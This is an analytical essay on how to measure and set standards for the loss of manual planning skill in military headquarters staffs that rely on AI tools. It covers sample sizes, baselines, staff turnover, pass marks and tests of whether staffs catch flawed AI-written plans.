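To measure recovery, the examiners need a definition of "recovered" that a single good day can't satisfy. Suppose the staff with a baseline of 58 scores 44 when it loses its AI, then 51, 59, 53, 57 and 58 over the next five weeks. If recovery means reaching the baseline once, the staff recovers in the second week, even though its score then drops. A stricter rule might require two scores in a row within three points of the baseline, which the staff wouldn't achieve until the fifth week. An army that expects three weeks' warning before losing its tools would conclude that the staff has enough time to recover under the first rule but not under the second.

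### How many options the examiners need

The Nellis crews produced viable options 48% of the time without AI. An army that wanted to know whether a year of AI use had lowered that rate to 38% could not rely on a small sample, because a staff that averages 48% will often produce only one or two viable options out of six.

Two conventions fix the size of the sample. The first is the 5% level, which means that if nothing has really changed, the test will report a change only 5% of the time. The second is 80% power, which means that if the share really has fallen to 38%, the test will detect the fall 80% of the time. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of options needed in each condition is:

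n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.10²

The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and 0.10 is the fall the examiners want to detect. The result is about 380 options before AI and 380 afterwards. At three options per session, that is about 127 sessions for each half of the comparison. A brigade that ran two sessions a week would need more than a year for each half, so no brigade could do this alone.

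Even 127 sessions is too few, because the formula assumes that the options are independent. The three options from one staff overlap, and a single misread fuel table can ruin all of them.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the three options in a set pass or fail independently, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. The required number of options grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1)ρ. If a staff has a 20% chance of making a mistake that ruins all three options, and each option otherwise has a 60% chance of success, ρ is about 0.23 and the factor is about 1.46.

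| Fall in viable share | Options needed each time, if independent | Sessions of three, if independent | Sessions of three, if ρ is 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% to 28% | 88 | 30 | 43 |
| 48% to 38% | 380 | 127 | 185 |
| 48% to 43% | 1,551 | 517 | 756 |

Detecting a fall in planning skill half as large takes roughly four times as much testing. An army could do enough testing to detect a collapse but probably not a slight decline, so a small study that found "no significant change" would not rule out quite a serious loss.

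Bringing the same staffs back for more sessions has limited benefit because a strong staff tends to be strong every time, so its results are also correlated across sessions. Suppose each staff completes four sessions, and the average correlation among its 12 options is 0.1. The factor becomes 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1, so the examiners need about 800 options, from 67 staffs, in each condition. If they compare different staffs in the two conditions, they need at least 38 staffs in each (380 × 0.1), however many sessions each staff completes.

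### Getting more from fewer staffs

The easiest improvement is to replace pass or fail with a graded score. A plan whose trucks arrive ten minutes late and a plan whose trucks never arrive both count as "not viable", so the result doesn't record how much worse the second plan is. If scores follow a bell curve, a study that splits them into pass and fail near the middle needs about 57% more results to detect the same change. Grades add some noise because judges disagree, but averaging the grades of several judges reduces it.

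The other big gain comes from comparing each staff with itself. Suppose staffs' scores typically vary by 15 points around the average (the standard deviation), and the examiners want to detect a ten-point loss. If they tested only once, at the end of the year, they would need about 36 staffs with AI and 36 without. If they also had a baseline score for each staff, they could compare how much the two groups had changed, so a staff that was always good would no longer distort the result. With a correlation of 0.7 between staffs' first and second scores, they would need about 22 staffs in each group.

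Dropping the comparison group would cut the total to about 13 staffs, each measured before and after, but then nobody could tell whether a fall in skill came from AI or from something else that happened that year.

Forty-four brigade staffs is still more than most armies have. An army with 30 could split them into two groups of 15 and would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 12 points. To detect a smaller loss, it could pool its brigades with battalion staffs, allied brigades or teams from its staff colleges. These groups have different average scores, so the examiners should assign AI randomly within each type and compare staffs only with others of the same type. Students may also lose skill faster or slower than experienced staffs. If so, the pooled average would not describe either group well.

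### Staffs that already use AI

The first measurement may no longer be possible for many headquarters, because by August 2027 a US staff that has never used AI may be hard to find. The brigade at Fort Polk had already spent a year working AI into its planning by April 2026, and Maven is in use across the US combatant commands. S. 4784 would speed up AI adoption by having the Pentagon build a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" and write a four-year strategy for adding models to GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI site.

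A late baseline makes the loss look smaller than it was. If a staff would have scored 60 before it had AI, but scored 50 when examiners first tested it and 48 at the end, the study would report a two-point decline and miss the ten points lost before the first test.

One partial substitute is to test staffs that adopt AI late, perhaps in the National Guard or in smaller allied armies. Those staffs may train less or have older equipment, so they make a better baseline for their own later performance than for an active US brigade's. Another is to use old records from the combat training centers. These go back further, but the staffs faced different missions, and nobody graded their options with this test in mind.

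Randomizing the rollout of the next tool is more promising. If the Army gives its brigades a planner such as COA-GPT, it can't equip all of them on the same day, so it could draw lots for the order. Brigades that receive the tool later would then serve as the comparison group for those that receive it earlier. This would measure the added effect of software that generates options, which may be the effect that matters most, since the Fort Polk staff still built its courses of action by hand. It would not measure any skill loss that earlier tools had already caused.

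The recovery measurement can also stand in for a missing baseline. If staffs plan without AI for two months and their scores climb from 45 to 57 and then level off, 57 is a reasonable estimate of what they can do when in practice. As an estimate of their past skill, it could be too high because they have just practiced unusually intensely, or too low if the people who once knew how to plan by hand have left.

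Usage records might help to show which staffs have relied on AI most. Under S. 4784, the Pentagon would brief Congress every year from 2027 to 2029 on how people use GenAI.mil, including what share of sessions involve planning and how often users come back. Frequent, sophisticated use would count as progress. The figures wouldn't measure what users can do without the site, but researchers could break down the same logs by brigade to check whether the heaviest users lose the most skill. This comparison would be weaker than a randomized one because struggling staffs may be the keenest to use AI.

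### Planners who change posts

Staff turnover can look like skill loss in a long study. If a third of a staff leaves each year, fewer than four in ten of its original members will remain after the 29 months that the bill's second report could cover.

Turnover also undoes much of the benefit of comparing each staff with itself. If it reduces the correlation between the first and second scores from 0.7 to 0.3, the number of staffs needed in each group rises from about 22 to about 50. The examiners would then do better to compare only the second scores, which requires 36 staffs per group.

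The comparison group solves part of the problem if it loses people at the same rate. A study could also keep the interval short by taking its baseline just after the summer, when many officers change posts, and finishing before the next summer. That would measure nine or ten months of AI use, so the three-year report would need several such studies rather than one long one.

Examiners can also track individual officers as they change jobs. An officer leaving the brigade could take a short test, such as finding the flaw in a convoy plan or working out a fuel requirement, and repeat it in the next job. These tests are quick, and an army has thousands of officers, so the sample would be much larger. But individual tests can't measure how well a staff plans together.

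### Choosing a pass mark

Under the WARP Act, Congress would learn how much skill people lose, but the act doesn't define how much loss is too much. It comes closest by requiring "measurable indicators" that separate helpful uses of AI from conditions that call for intervention. The official in charge would choose the indicators, and a unit that did badly on them would face no consequences. The defense bill is a little stricter about people who supervise autonomous weapons or AI used in lethal targeting. It would require regular checks of their ability to identify targets and assess threats manually, but it also sets no passing score. The rule would not cover ordinary planning staffs.

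Past performance is the obvious standard, and it suits the bill's emphasis on returning to baseline. It reveals declines well, but the earlier score may not have been good enough. The standard can also fall with each test. If an army passes any staff that scores at least 90% of its previous result, a staff could go from 60 to 54 to 49 to 45 and pass every time, despite losing a quarter of its original score. Comparing every result with the first one would prevent this.

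A mission minimum bases the standard on what the commander needs. If a brigade has 24 hours before an attack and its staff may use a third of that time to plan, the staff must produce a workable plan within eight hours. This standard doesn't require a baseline, so it still works for staffs that have used AI for years. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which missions to use. Eight hours may be generous for an attack along a familiar road but far too short for a river crossing, and a headquarters that fears failure will argue for the easier mission.

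A pass mark also has to allow for luck. Suppose a staff passes an audit if it meets the deadline with a workable recommendation on at least four problems out of five. A good staff that succeeds on 90% of problems would pass about 92% of audits, but a weak one that succeeds on only half would pass about 19%. With ten problems and a pass mark of eight, the good staff would pass about 93% of audits and the weak one about 5%. Judging one brigade fairly takes far fewer sessions than measuring a ten-point decline across an army, though ten days of testing is still a lot to ask.

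The third possibility is to test whether a staff can catch a bad AI plan. Examiners could plant a fatal flaw in four of ten AI-written plans and give the staff all ten. They must also count how many sound plans the staff rejects. A staff that finds three of the four flaws and rejects one sound plan is more useful than one that finds all four and rejects five, because the second staff has rejected nine of the ten plans and barely distinguished the sound ones from the flawed ones.

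This test is probably too easy, because people who know that examiners have planted errors will search for them. If 97% of the tool's options were viable, a staff would normally see one bad plan in 33 and have little reason to keep looking. A more realistic test would include a few flawed plans in months of ordinary exercises. It would take longer, and the examiners would need to step in before anyone acted on a flawed plan.

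The mission minimum is the best pass mark for a staff that may lose its tools, and comparing the staff with the fixed baseline gives early warning that its skill is falling toward that minimum. A staff that mainly checks AI-made plans also needs the third test. The examiners should report the results separately, so that skill at spotting errors can't hide an inability to write a plan.

The Pentagon should also decide before the first audit what happens to a brigade that fails, whether that is more practice, extra planners or a different mission. If it waits until the scores come in, it will be tempted to set the passing score at a level most brigades already meet.
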